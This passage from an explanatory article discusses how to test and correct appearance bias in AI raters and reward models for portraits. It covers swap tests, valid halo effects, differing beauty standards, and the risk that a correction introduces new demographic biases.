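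There is no reason to assume that an AI rater is neutral, so developers should test it as they would test people. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests 26 multimodal judges for nine other types of bias by altering the question, the image or the answer. Developers could test for appearance bias in the same way by changing only the face.

Unlike people, AI raters don't remember earlier questions unless the developer includes them, so a developer can show a model the same two answers twice, exchange the faces the second time, and average the log-odds. This cancels out the appearance term, as in a swap test. It doubles the cost of each label, but that may still be much cheaper than hiring people. A text-only model that reads the transcript is cheaper still. Neither method helps with portraits, where the face can't be exchanged without changing the output.

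### What a correction can cost

Any method of reducing appearance bias can also remove useful information. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, reviews the halo effect and distinguishes valid from invalid halo. Halo is valid when a good overall impression predicts the specific quality that raters are judging, and suppressing it then makes their ratings worse. In portraits, a clean rendering can make a face look both sharper and more attractive, so adjusting ratings for attractiveness may also remove some of the credit for fidelity. The risk is smaller when raters judge the accuracy of an assistant's answers, because they can judge the words without seeing the face.

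A correction for appearance bias also depends on someone's standard of beauty. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) treats attractiveness scores, whether from people or computers, as measures of particular standards rather than objective measures of beauty. The paper uses three computer models trained on ratings from different populations. Developers could do the same and check whether their correction still works under another population's standard.

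Multimodal models may be poor substitutes for these predictors, since *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that they systematically overrate facial attractiveness. Overrating every face by the same amount would not affect the correction, because b1 would absorb the difference, but overrating some groups more than others would distort it. For example, if a predictor gives young women higher scores than people do, the correction will penalise pictures of young women too heavily. HPSv2.0 was already biased towards men, so correcting it with such a predictor would make that bias worse. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing one demographic bias intensified another. A developer should therefore check for gender, age and ethnicity bias again after any correction for attractiveness.

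Finally, some users want to choose how a character looks. The correction has no term for the prompt, so it would also penalise an attractive face when someone has asked for a glamorous film star. Mannering and colleagues' own rule implies that developers should switch the correction off for such requests.

When the prompt doesn't mention looks, the face still depends on the image generator's defaults, even with a corrected reward model. A developer could let the user choose from several equally well-made portraits that differ in attractiveness and age, and record the choice as a preference about looks rather than a judgment about image quality.
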